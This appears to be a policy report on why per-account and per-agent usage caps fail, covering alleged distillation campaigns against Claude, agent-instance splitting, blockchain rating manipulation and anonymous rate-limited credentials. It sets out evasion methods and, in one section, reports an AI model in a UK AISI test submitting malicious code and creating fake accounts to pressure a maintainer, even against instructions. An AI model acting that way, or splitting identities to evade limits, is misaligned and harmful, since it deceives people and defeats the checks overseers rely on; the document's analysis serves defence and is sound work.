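In June Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Lawfare reports. By September it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies. For some of them it gave enough detail to calculate how heavily they used each account:

| Alleged campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
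|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 282 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests | 5,380 | nearly 300,000 | 10 | 6 |

The averages assume that every account was active throughout, and that Zhipu's 273 accounts carried all the exchanges in its row.

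A cap of 100 exchanges a day, as in this report's opening example, would not have stopped Moonshot, Xiaomi or the earlier Alibaba campaign if they had spread their requests evenly. At its peak, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts, not many more than it had allegedly used in the spring. Verifying them all by phone would cost $7,800 at the American price of 26 cents each. The accounts would also need payment cards and internet connections, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of developing a leading AI model.

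Moonshot's requests were so thinly spread partly because they came from real people. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept some exchanges for training. A search for repetitive requests would probably miss these requests because the users' tasks were ordinary and varied. The users didn't know that Moonshot was sending their data, some of it sensitive, to another company.

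SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from services that pass users' requests on to the model. A company that buys answers this way needs no account, and every user whose conversations it buys may have stayed within their own limit, so caps on accounts can't prevent this. The provider can try to cut off the services that save and sell the records.

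Some companies shared accounts instead of splitting activity across them. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. Sharing a flat-fee account saves money while the group's combined use stays below the cap, but once the group reaches it, splitting activity across more accounts becomes worthwhile. The agencies advised providers to look for accounts that use far more than a typical subscriber, or that reach their maximum as soon as they open.

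### Whether bans reduced the activity

When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group. Anthropic's later figures suggest that the total number of requests did not fall. Anthropic counted over 151 million Alibaba exchanges from May to July. If the count in its June letter was complete, at most 28.8 million of those came before 6 June, which leaves at least 122 million for the following eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day during the period the letter covered. The real increase could be smaller, because Anthropic may have found earlier exchanges that it had missed.

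Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity skills after Anthropic's safeguards made the model's answers less useful. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

Closing accounts sooner raises the identity cost *f* in the break-even arithmetic. Anthropic has also tried to reduce *v*, the value of each exchange. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, which makes a copied answer less useful for training no matter how many accounts a controller has.

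*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes further measures that Anthropic announced in October. The company lowered suspected distillers' limits in stages, closed tens of thousands of accounts, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. Anthropic estimated that its measures had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%. That estimate does not show how many false accounts remained.

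Some outside evidence suggests that the defences had an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had missed the planned release of its next flagship model. An anonymous source blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is one person's account of one model, and in the same week Zhipu released a smaller model that it said performed as well as much larger ones. Still, the account is consistent with the view that making answers less useful was more effective than closing accounts.

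### Sharing information and government action

A company that spreads its requests among several AI providers can look ordinary to each one, like a customer who deposits cash at several banks. In February Anthropic was sharing technical details of suspicious activity with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. 台灣產經新聞網 reported that by July OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together on detection through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft.

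The White House promised in April to share intelligence about foreign distillation with American developers (The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*). The security agencies later urged providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records. This cooperation is needed because AI providers, unlike American banks, do not all send reports to one government database. However, if one provider wrongly links an honest customer to a distillation campaign and shares that finding, the customer may lose access everywhere at once.

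Providers also have mixed incentives because, like Ticketmaster with its brokers, they earn money from accounts that break the rules. Anthropic acknowledged that its October measures cost it revenue. It called on other providers to adopt similar measures, since distillers would otherwise move to the provider with the weakest defences.

The government has been reluctant to punish the companies directly. An official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to them, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Zhou found that the administration had still not listed any Chinese AI developer over distillation by mid-October. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced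 American chips in overseas data centres, which may slow their training but does not stop them from opening accounts.

Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three companies when Lichtenberg wrote in February. Winning one would require evidence that holds up in court, and probably a defendant with assets an American court could reach.

### The cost to legitimate users

In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine students, researchers and new businesses therefore have to prove more about themselves, and a new business may have little evidence to offer. Anthropic can also require proof of identity from the holder of any account that shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it closes the account if the holder doesn't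 provide it. Honest users in unsupported countries lose access along with people distilling its models.

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its October detection system below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a million honest accounts would produce fewer than 1,000 false alarms. If it applies to requests, a user who sends 1,000 requests a month could trigger almost one false alarm a month on average.

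The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. If Anthropic closes an honest customer's account, the customer knows about it and can complain. The security agencies recommend "subtly" altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which could lead an honest customer flagged by mistake to rely on a worse answer without finding out.

Stricter identity checks would work best against accounts in invented names, and less well against stolen credentials or nominees. A reseller can also register as a business, as MiniMax allegedly did through a shell company with no visible connection to it. Checking who owns each business customer would catch some of these shell companies, but every small company would have to supply the same paperwork.

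## Caps on AI agent instances

A cap on each agent instance is much easier to get around than a cap on each account, because starting another instance requires no phone number or payment card. A controller running several instances can exceed the cap in total without trying to.

### What counts as one instance

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent instance, which has its own history, memory and tools, to a process on a computer. One chip can handle requests for several instances at once, so an instance isn't a physical object, and an operator has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

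Counting agents is hard when agents start other agents. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that offers to speed up a homeowner's internet connection. The homeowner accepts, and the assistant starts 17 copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model, while a group of small, cheap agents tests the equipment. Three months later the FBI wants to know who used a defence contractor's network without permission, but the small agents no longer exist. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as 18. Such numbers are already realistic, as the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 says the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

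A controller can also avoid a per-instance cap by replacing each instance before it reaches the cap. Suppose each instance may take 100 actions a day. One stops after 90 and leaves a summary, and a new instance reads the summary and continues with a full allowance. The controller never runs more than one instance at a time, yet has no effective limit on its daily actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents on long tasks already write summaries like this because they have to manage how much text the model is working with.

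Low starting limits make new accounts less useful for splitting activity, but they don't suit agent instances either. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that AI agents maintain together, in which newcomers have the least influence until they build up a record. Under these rules, an honest instance that finishes its job in ten minutes would always be a newcomer, so the record has to belong to something that lasts longer, such as the owner's account.

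Punishing an instance has little effect for the same reason. Johnson points out that many agents remember nothing from one interaction to the next, so an agent may not know that it broke a rule yesterday and lost some privileges. The system has to block the agent because it can't rely on the agent to learn.

### Working at human pace

A service could cap each agent at the pace of a person. If an office worker can write 40 emails an hour, a mail service might allow each agent 40 an hour. A thousand instances could then send 40,000 an hour. The worker would send 320 emails in an eight-hour day, but the instances could run around the clock and send 960,000 a day, as many as 3,000 workers.

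A pace limit does slow down work that has to happen in a fixed order. Suppose a task takes one instance 100 hours at human pace, and ten of those hours are steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand instances can divide the other 90 hours of work and finish it in under six minutes, but the ten hours remain, so the whole task gets done only about ten times as fast. However, many of the activities people want to cap, such as sending messages or buying tickets, have few steps of this kind.

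Chan and colleagues mention that websites might recognise agents by their speed. If a visitor is faster than the average person, a site could monitor it more closely or offer it fewer functions. Each of the 1,000 instances would pass this test.

Extra instances are also cheap. Most of an agent's computing cost depends on how much it does, so 5,000 actions cost roughly the same whether one instance takes them or 50 do. The main extra cost is having each new instance read its instructions. If that costs two cents, which is then *f* in the break-even arithmetic, 50 instances add $1, whereas verifying 50 American accounts by phone would cost $13.

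### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in January 2026. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. A simple program could register millions of agents because Moltbook didn't limit the rate of registration. The site also didn't check that an agent was an AI, so people could post as agents.

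If Moltbook had allowed each agent ten posts a day, an owner with the average of 88 agents could have made 880 posts a day. The typical owner may have had far fewer agents. For example, if 16,000 of the owners had one agent each, the other 1,000 would have averaged nearly 1,500.

Moltbook didn't restrict how many agents a person could have, so the ratio isn't evidence of cheating. Wiz thinks the ratio is high mostly because such sites are new. It does show that when registration is free, the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them.

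Wiz could calculate the ratio only because Moltbook's database recorded an owner for each agent, so the site already had most of the information it needed to apply a limit per owner. That limit would have been only as effective as the site's checks on owners, whom it identified by email address and social media name.

### Agent identities on public blockchains

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, where others can look them up and rate them. No central operator approves the registrations. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026.

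Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch of the standard in late January until 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
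| Wallets that rated agents | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of those flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registrations were placeholders, so the number of registered agents greatly overstates the number at work.

The ownership figures are hard to interpret because a wallet (a blockchain account) doesn't always correspond to one controller. Some of the concentration comes from platforms that register agents for other people. One of these, Nookplot, received 6,975 registrations on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. A controller can also spread agents over many wallets, so the more even ownership on BNB Smart Chain doesn't show that the agents had many independent owners.

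The ratings show how cheap identities undermine a rule that depends on them. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but only from the owner's registered address, so the owner can use a new wallet instead. An agent's basic score is the average of its ratings. If *n* ratings average *m*, raising the average to a target *t* takes

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more, both of 100, to reach 90. An agent with 400 such ratings needs 200, which would still cost only 54 cents on Base. For the median agent on each blockchain, a single rating was enough. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of changing its score.

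Ratings don't have to be between 0 and 100, which makes manipulation even easier. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero.

A new wallet needs money before it can pay its first transaction fee, so Xiong and colleagues used funding records to find reviewers with a common controller. They traced who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, then who first funded that sender, and so on. If several trails led back to the same source, they flagged those reviewers as Sybils. They excluded money from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), which can fund many unrelated people.

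A shared source of money is only moderate evidence of a shared controller, because an exchange's ordinary account can pay many unrelated customers. The evidence is stronger for the largest groups, where reviewers moved through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated. Looking for shared funding misses a controller who funds each wallet from a different source. The share for BNB Smart Chain represents only about 45 wallets.

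Removing the flagged ratings left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base and 77.9% of those on BNB Smart Chain with no ratings. For agents that still had other ratings, the flagged ones had raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of nine on BNB Smart Chain.

The study measures manipulation of reputations, not evasion of caps. ERC-8004 doesn't limit how much an agent may do, and the reviewers may have been people with scripts instead of AI agents. But a cap on each address would have the same weakness as the ban on rating one's own agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal (the person or organisation behind the addresses) by grouping addresses that share a funder or a verified identity. This form of aggregation will miss some groups.

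Zhang and colleagues propose a way to limit losses without finding the false identities. In their system, each agent trusts certain other agents up to a fixed amount, and a payment must travel along a chain of these links. Suppose honest agents have two links to a fraudster's agents, each with a $10 limit. Even if the fraudster adds 10,000 identities, every payment from an honest agent has to cross one of the two links, so honest agents never have more than $20 at risk at once. The total paid over time can be much more than $20, because a payment that goes well frees the capacity it used.

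This system protects agents that pay others. It doesn't limit what a controller's agents can do elsewhere. Honest newcomers also have to earn or pay for their first link.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two possible meanings of identifying an AI. "Thin" identity links each of an AI's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity tells AI agents apart by sorting them into lasting units with stable and consistent goals.

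In the story of the slow internet connection, thin identity would show that the assistant and its copies were working for the homeowner. It wouldn't settle whether they were one agent or 18, but a pooled limit doesn't depend on that, because it applies to the homeowner's total.

Thick identity matters if the law is to act on AIs directly, for example by taking away their money or their permission to operate. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need to do this because owners can't supervise everything their agents do. A penalty that falls on the wrong AI would not deter the one that caused the harm.

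Their solution to both problems is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's unique digital certificate. A managing AI would hold the certificate and could give other AIs narrower permissions. The human owners provide thin identity. Thick identity is meant to develop over time, since an AI that depends on the company's money has a reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals.

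An A-corp would be a better unit for a cap than an instance. If a service allowed each A-corp 1,000 actions, an A-corp could not raise its limit by starting more sub-agents. But an owner with ten A-corps would have 10,000 actions, so the service would still have to total actions by owner, and nominees could still hide the real owner. AIs that acted without a certificate would be outside the system. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

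Other objections are broader:

- **Treating software like a person.** Arbel and colleagues don't assume that AIs are conscious, only that competent ones will avoid penalties that set back their goals. Johnson's point about memory is a reason to doubt this for a single instance. An A-corp's bank balance would outlast its instances, but whatever AI is in charge at the time still has to respond to it.
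- **Treacherous turns.** An AI might behave well until it is powerful enough not to need to. Fines deter such an AI only while it has something to lose.
- **Gradual loss of human control.** Companies run by AIs could come to hold a large share of wealth and influence. Human ownership is a weak safeguard if the owners collect the profits and stop paying attention.

These objections are mostly about giving AIs legal powers of their own. An operator that just wants to cap total use can avoid them because it needs only thin identity.

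### Linking an agent to its owner

Chan and colleagues describe more modest tools. "Identity binding" verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep this link private and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer to criminal investigators. An "agent ID" identifies a single instance and can carry other information, such as which agent started it.

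| Proposal | What it identifies | What a cap could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | The person or company responsible | All of an owner's agents |
| Agent ID | One instance, and possibly the agent that started it | One instance, or an agent and all its sub-agents |
| A-corp | A company that humans own and AIs run | Everything under the company's certificate |

Agent IDs alone don't prevent splitting, because 50 instances can have 50 valid IDs. They help enforce a cap if they record which agent started each instance and for whom. Today's login tokens don't provide this record. A token shows one service which account an agent is using, but it can't link sub-agents to the agent that created them or track an agent across services.

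*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a fingerprint of its underlying model. The fingerprint could reveal that someone had secretly replaced the model, but it can't show how many copies are running, because exact copies have the same fingerprint. The proposal would also tie an agent's actions to a human who has authorised them for a limited time, which is more useful for caps.

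All of these tools have drawbacks. Agent IDs can be stolen, and they help only if other parties recognise them. A leaked log of an agent's activity could show attackers which services its owner uses. Identity binding reduces anonymity, which can discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues don't think it suits every use of agents.

### One budget for 56 agents

Suppose an owner starts a root agent, which starts five sub-agents, and each of those starts ten of its own. There are 1 + 5 + 50 = 56 instances, so a cap of 100 actions per instance permits 5,600 in total. If each of the last 50 starts ten more, there are 556 instances, and the cap permits 55,600. A pooled limit of 1,000 actions across all instances stays the same in both cases.

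Dividing the 1,000 actions equally would give each of the 56 instances only 17. Busy instances would run out while idle ones had actions to spare. But if all 56 can draw freely on the pool, one sub-agent and its helpers could use it up. A compromise is to give each of the five groups a ceiling of 300. The ceilings add up to more than the pool, which is also how Linux control groups can share out memory. A day's work might then look like this:

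| Who acts | Instances | Permitted at 100 each | Limit with a pool | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root agent | 1 | 100 | no separate limit | 40 |
| Group A | 11 | 1,100 | 300 | 300 |
| Group B | 11 | 1,100 | 300 | 280 |
| Group C | 11 | 1,100 | 300 | 200 |
| Group D | 11 | 1,100 | 300 | 130 |
| Group E | 11 | 1,100 | 300 | 50 |
| Total | 56 | 5,600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Group A stops when it reaches its own ceiling. The other groups stop when the total reaches 1,000, although each is still below 300.

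The software that keeps the total has to reserve each action before the agent takes it. Suppose the agents have used 990 actions and all 56 check the total at the same moment. Each sees that ten are left, and if each takes one, the total reaches 1,046. Zhang and colleagues solve the same problem for payments by checking and reserving capacity in a single step. Reservations also need a time limit, or an instance that ends early will tie up actions that no other instance can use.

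Where the software counts actions also matters. An agent can write a program that sends 10,000 requests and start it with one command. A budget that counts the agent's commands would record one action, while one that counts requests as they leave the owner's network would record all 10,000.

### Several owners and several providers

A shared budget works best when one organisation runs all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes this from two harder situations, in which no single organisation controls every agent. Several organisations may run agents under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public networks with no central authority.

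Suppose three companies put their agents to work on one project, and each company has a budget of 1,000 actions. The project can then use 3,000 actions. The companies also have to decide whose budget the actions count against when one company's agent asks another's for help. If they count against the helper's budget, agents can save their own budgets by passing work to others. Counting them against the requesting company's budget avoids this, but the companies then need a shared record that they all trust. The requesting agent could instead hand over part of its budget with the request, say 50 actions, so that the total stays the same.

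One owner can also use several providers. If four AI companies each allow 1,000 instances, the owner can run 4,000. An owner who wants to control spending or contain mistakes can count instances across all four. But if the limit exists to restrain the owner, the owner has no reason to keep that count honestly. Providers could compare records, as some have begun to do in response to the distillation campaigns, but they would need a reliable way to recognise the same owner. No provider can count instances of freely available models that run on the owner's own computers.

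### Agents that open accounts elsewhere

An agent can also open accounts on other services, where its owner's budget doesn't apply. This happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge. The models had internet access, and the testers had turned off the developers' misuse filters. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

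Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it did so to solve the challenge. The report also says that faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by the intended route. Agents took unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. These figures don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

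The agent carried out a Sybil attack, although it wasn't trying to exceed a cap. A budget could have limited how many actions the agent took, but the maintainer could not have used it to tell that the accounts belonged together. If an outside account can run its own software, work can also continue there after the owner's budget has run out.

One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. A single budget for all of the institute's tests would have covered these agents together, while a separate budget for each run would not.

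An instruction not to open outside accounts may not be enough. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the incident in a simulation and edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and a section instructing the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. The simulation tested attacks on the software project, not account opening, but the result is a good reason to enforce limits with software that the agent doesn't control. UK AISI has since begun adding tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

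A service that can't tell which agents belong together can still limit their total activity, just as price bands apply to everyone who trades a share. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, which a service could slow down or close in an emergency while people continued to use the main site. If a service can handle 10,000 actions a day and reserves 6,000 for people, a controller with 1,000 agents can crowd out other agents but not people. This works only if agents use their own channel. Faster access might attract many of them, but an agent that can operate the main site can pass for a person.

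### What instance caps are good for

A cap on each instance works better against accidents than against evasion. Suppose one of the 56 agents gets stuck retrying a failed booking. If the only limit is the shared pool of 1,000 actions, that agent can use them all and stop the other 55. With an additional cap of 100 per instance, it wastes at most 100 and leaves 900 for the rest. The cap works here because a program stuck in a loop usually doesn't start a second copy of itself to get another allowance.

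Agent IDs help for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues compare them to the process IDs that let an operating system restrict one program without shutting down the others. A service that receives the repeated bookings could use the ID to block the instance making them instead of the owner's whole account.

Pace limits also help. If an instance can take only ten actions a minute and someone notices a fault after five minutes, at most 50 actions may need undoing. Without the limit, there might be thousands. This depends on someone watching, and one person can't watch 56 agents at once.

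Some faults affect many instances. If an agent keeps starting new copies, the owner needs a limit on the number of instances. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, as Johnson notes of agents that judge each other's work. If all 50 of the lowest-level agents misread an instruction in the same way, a cap of 100 each permits 5,000 wrong actions, while the pool permits only 1,000.

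The drawback of a low cap is that some legitimate tasks need more than 100 actions. If the cap stops an agent outright, its owner will learn to divide long tasks among several instances. The owner can instead treat 100 as a threshold for review, at which an agent pauses until it gets permission to draw more actions from the pool. The owner can grant most requests, because a wrong decision can't take the total above 1,000. A person or a separate program should make that decision, because the agent that started the paused one may run on the same model and have misread the same instruction.

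## Credentials that limit each person without naming them

American pharmacies' purchase records and India's investor numbers can be used to total a person's activity, but they also reveal what that person buys or owns. Cryptographers have proposed ways to enforce a cap without such records.

A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a real person who has only one credential from that issuer. An *anonymous rate-limited credential* lets its holder make a fixed number of requests that the service cannot link to one another. In the break-even arithmetic, a personhood credential limits *n*, the number of identities, while a rate-limited credential enforces *c*, the cap on each.

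### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which people enrol with an issuer, which checks that each applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. A state, for example, could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. Some of the evidence has to come from the physical world, such as a passport or a visit in person, because AI systems can't pass as people offline. The issuer is the trusted certifier that Douceur's result requires.

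When someone joins a service, their phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The service also gets a pseudonym, which stays the same whenever that person returns but is different on every other service. A forum can therefore refuse someone who tries to open a second account, because the pseudonym matches the first. If the same person joins a dating site, the two sites can't tell from the credential that they share a user, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

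A service can also allow several accounts per credential, or ban a pseudonym so that the person behind it can't simply sign up again.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single issuer decides who may take part. Each person is therefore limited to one credential per issuer, not one overall. If a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can have five accounts. That is a big improvement for a forum overrun by someone with 5,000 accounts, but it would still let a determined minority win a close vote.

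### How to count to 1,000 without recognising anyone

Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify a rate-limited credential called ARC. They wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose a website allows 1,000 requests a day:

1. **Issue.** The user's software picks a random secret number, *s*, and sends it to the issuer in disguised form. The issuer returns a credential tied to *s* without learning what *s* is.
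2. **Derive a one-time proof.** For each request, the software takes the next number, *i*, from a counter that runs from 0 to 999. It computes a tag, *B*/(*s* + *i*), where *B* is a value that anyone can work out from the site's name and the date. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is valid and that *i* is between 0 and 999. The site sees neither *s* nor *i*.
3. **Check that it is new.** The site verifies the proof and compares the tag with those it has already accepted. If the tag is new, the site stores it and answers the request.
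4. **Refuse after 1,000.** The software has now used every number from 0 to 999. If it tries 1,000, the proof fails. If it reuses an earlier number, it produces a tag that the site already has.

A small example shows how the tags hide their origin. Suppose arithmetic works like a clock with 13 hours, *B* is 1 and the secret is 4. The first three tags are 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which on this clock are 10, 8 and 11, because 4 × 10, 5 × 8 and 6 × 11 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The site receives 10, 8 and 11, which have no obvious connection. With numbers this small, anyone could undo the division and get 4, 5 and 6, which are consecutive and so link the tags to one user. ARC uses arithmetic in which nobody knows how to undo the division on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

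The method is practical, but it can take more server time than single-use tokens. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, compares an ARC credential with 1,000 such tokens. Issuing the credential took the server 1.35 milliseconds, against 99 for the tokens, but checking each use took 0.74 milliseconds instead of 0.057. A user who makes all 1,000 requests therefore takes up about 741 milliseconds of server time with ARC and 156 with tokens. Cloudflare tested an earlier version without the proof that *i* is in range, so the 2026 version probably takes longer.

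### Why 1,000 requests per credential is not 1,000 per person

Someone with 50 ARC credentials can make 50,000 requests, and all of them will pass the checks. The site can't detect this because it can't link even two requests from the same credential. The issuer can't detect it from the applications either, because Yun and colleagues designed them so that two from one person look the same as two from different people.

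Somebody therefore has to control who gets a credential. Cloudflare suggests that AI platforms could do this for their customers' agents by having each customer log in before collecting a fixed allowance of credentials. A platform that gave out too many credentials would risk losing the issuer's trust. But this would limit each account rather than each person.

A personhood credential could fill this gap if each one entitled its holder to a single ARC credential a day:

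| Who can get an ARC credential | Credentials under one controller | Requests a day at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an email address | one per address | no fixed limit |
| One per person, from one issuer | 1 | 1,000 |
| One per person, from each of five issuers | 5 | 5,000 |
| The same five issuers, with 20 nominees helping | 105 | 105,000 |

These figures are for one site. The companion IETF draft applies the limit to each site separately, so a person with one credential could make 10,000 requests a day across ten sites.

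### Standards work in 2026

A simpler system, Privacy Pass, is already widely used. It gives people single-use tokens that a site can check but can't trace. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports billions of tokens a day on its network, mostly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Since 2022, Apple has used a version that relies on Apple hardware to limit how many tokens each user gets.

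The Privacy Pass working group adopted Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) in October 2025, on condition that cryptographers approve it, according to IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. The group stopped work on ARC in July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version that would protect users' privacy from quantum computers, according to the official history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

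A powerful enough quantum computer could undo the division in real tags as easily as anyone can in the toy version. Someone who saved today's tags could then work out which came from the same user. Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that existing Privacy Pass tokens don't have this weakness. A quantum computer could forge new ones but not link old ones to the people who received them.

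The draft standard *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) proposes a credential that works more like a prepaid card. It holds a balance that the site can't see, and after each request the site returns a new credential with a smaller balance. The site can deduct more for suspicious requests, or cut a user off by not returning a credential, whereas an ARC holder can always use the full 1,000. The drawback is that users must wait for each new credential before making another request.

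In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a broader project, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. It was still not live at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026).

In PACT, as Mozilla (2026) describes it, any website could vouch for users who have something hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. PACT doesn't require proof that each user is a different person. The user's browser exchanges the website's endorsement for a credential with an adjustable limit. The site that accepts the credential learns that a website it trusts has vouched for the user, but not which website.

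This secrecy prevents the site from telling a strong endorsement from a weak one, so it has to give all newcomers the same starting limit. Mozilla says that limit would in practice suit the weakest source. If the site accepts phone numbers as well as $10 subscriptions, an attacker will use phone numbers. Mozilla calls phone numbers "naturally scarce", while Adler and colleagues say they are not scarce enough, which is the better case given that an American verification costs 26 cents. The site can still start everyone low and raise the limit for those who behave well.

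### World's iris scans

World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the largest attempt at a personhood credential in recent reporting. A device called the Orb scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. According to Analytics Drift, World then deletes the images and keeps only an anonymous proof.

Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, says the Orb had verified more than 18 million people by July 2026, and that people had used World ID proofs more than 475 million times since the launch three years earlier. That is about 26 uses per verified person, so most people do not yet use World ID routinely online. Coverage is also uneven. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) cites roughly 1.1 million users in North America, so a website that required World ID would turn away nearly all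 Americans.

World has also launched a tool that lets artists reserve tickets for verified people, which would stop a ticket broker from buying them through accounts in invented names.

### Selling and lending credentials

Like the pharmacies' ID check, a personhood credential doesn't stop someone from recruiting other people to use theirs on their behalf. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge if services don't limit how often people can use a credential. People in these farms would verify accounts and then hand them to bots, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell humans from software).

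The clearest evidence of such a trade comes from older kinds of verification. Adler and colleagues report that criminals can buy photos of people holding up their passports. They also cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, a range so wide that the market's size remains very uncertain. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, lists the covert acquisition of World IDs as a risk but does not estimate how often it happens.

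Renting a credential could easily be profitable. Key Investment Group allegedly paid strangers up to $25 for an account and an early-sale code. If a nominee rents out a personhood credential for $25, and it allows 1,000 requests a day worth one cent each, the controller recovers the money in two and a half days.

The privacy protections make a borrowed credential more valuable. The controller can use it on every service that accepts it, and a service that catches the controller can't warn the others, because each knows the nominee by a different pseudonym. Issuers can make holders prove themselves again regularly, so that the controller needs the nominee's continued help. Nominees who lend out their access to a service also lose it themselves, but this deters only people who wanted to use that service.

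### Objections and replies

Many people could not get a credential. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to keep one. They suggest using credentials for optional features instead of basic access. Mozilla would let people without an endorsement solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do now, but it also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. Attackers will use this route if it gives full access, but limiting it would give people without credentials a worse service.

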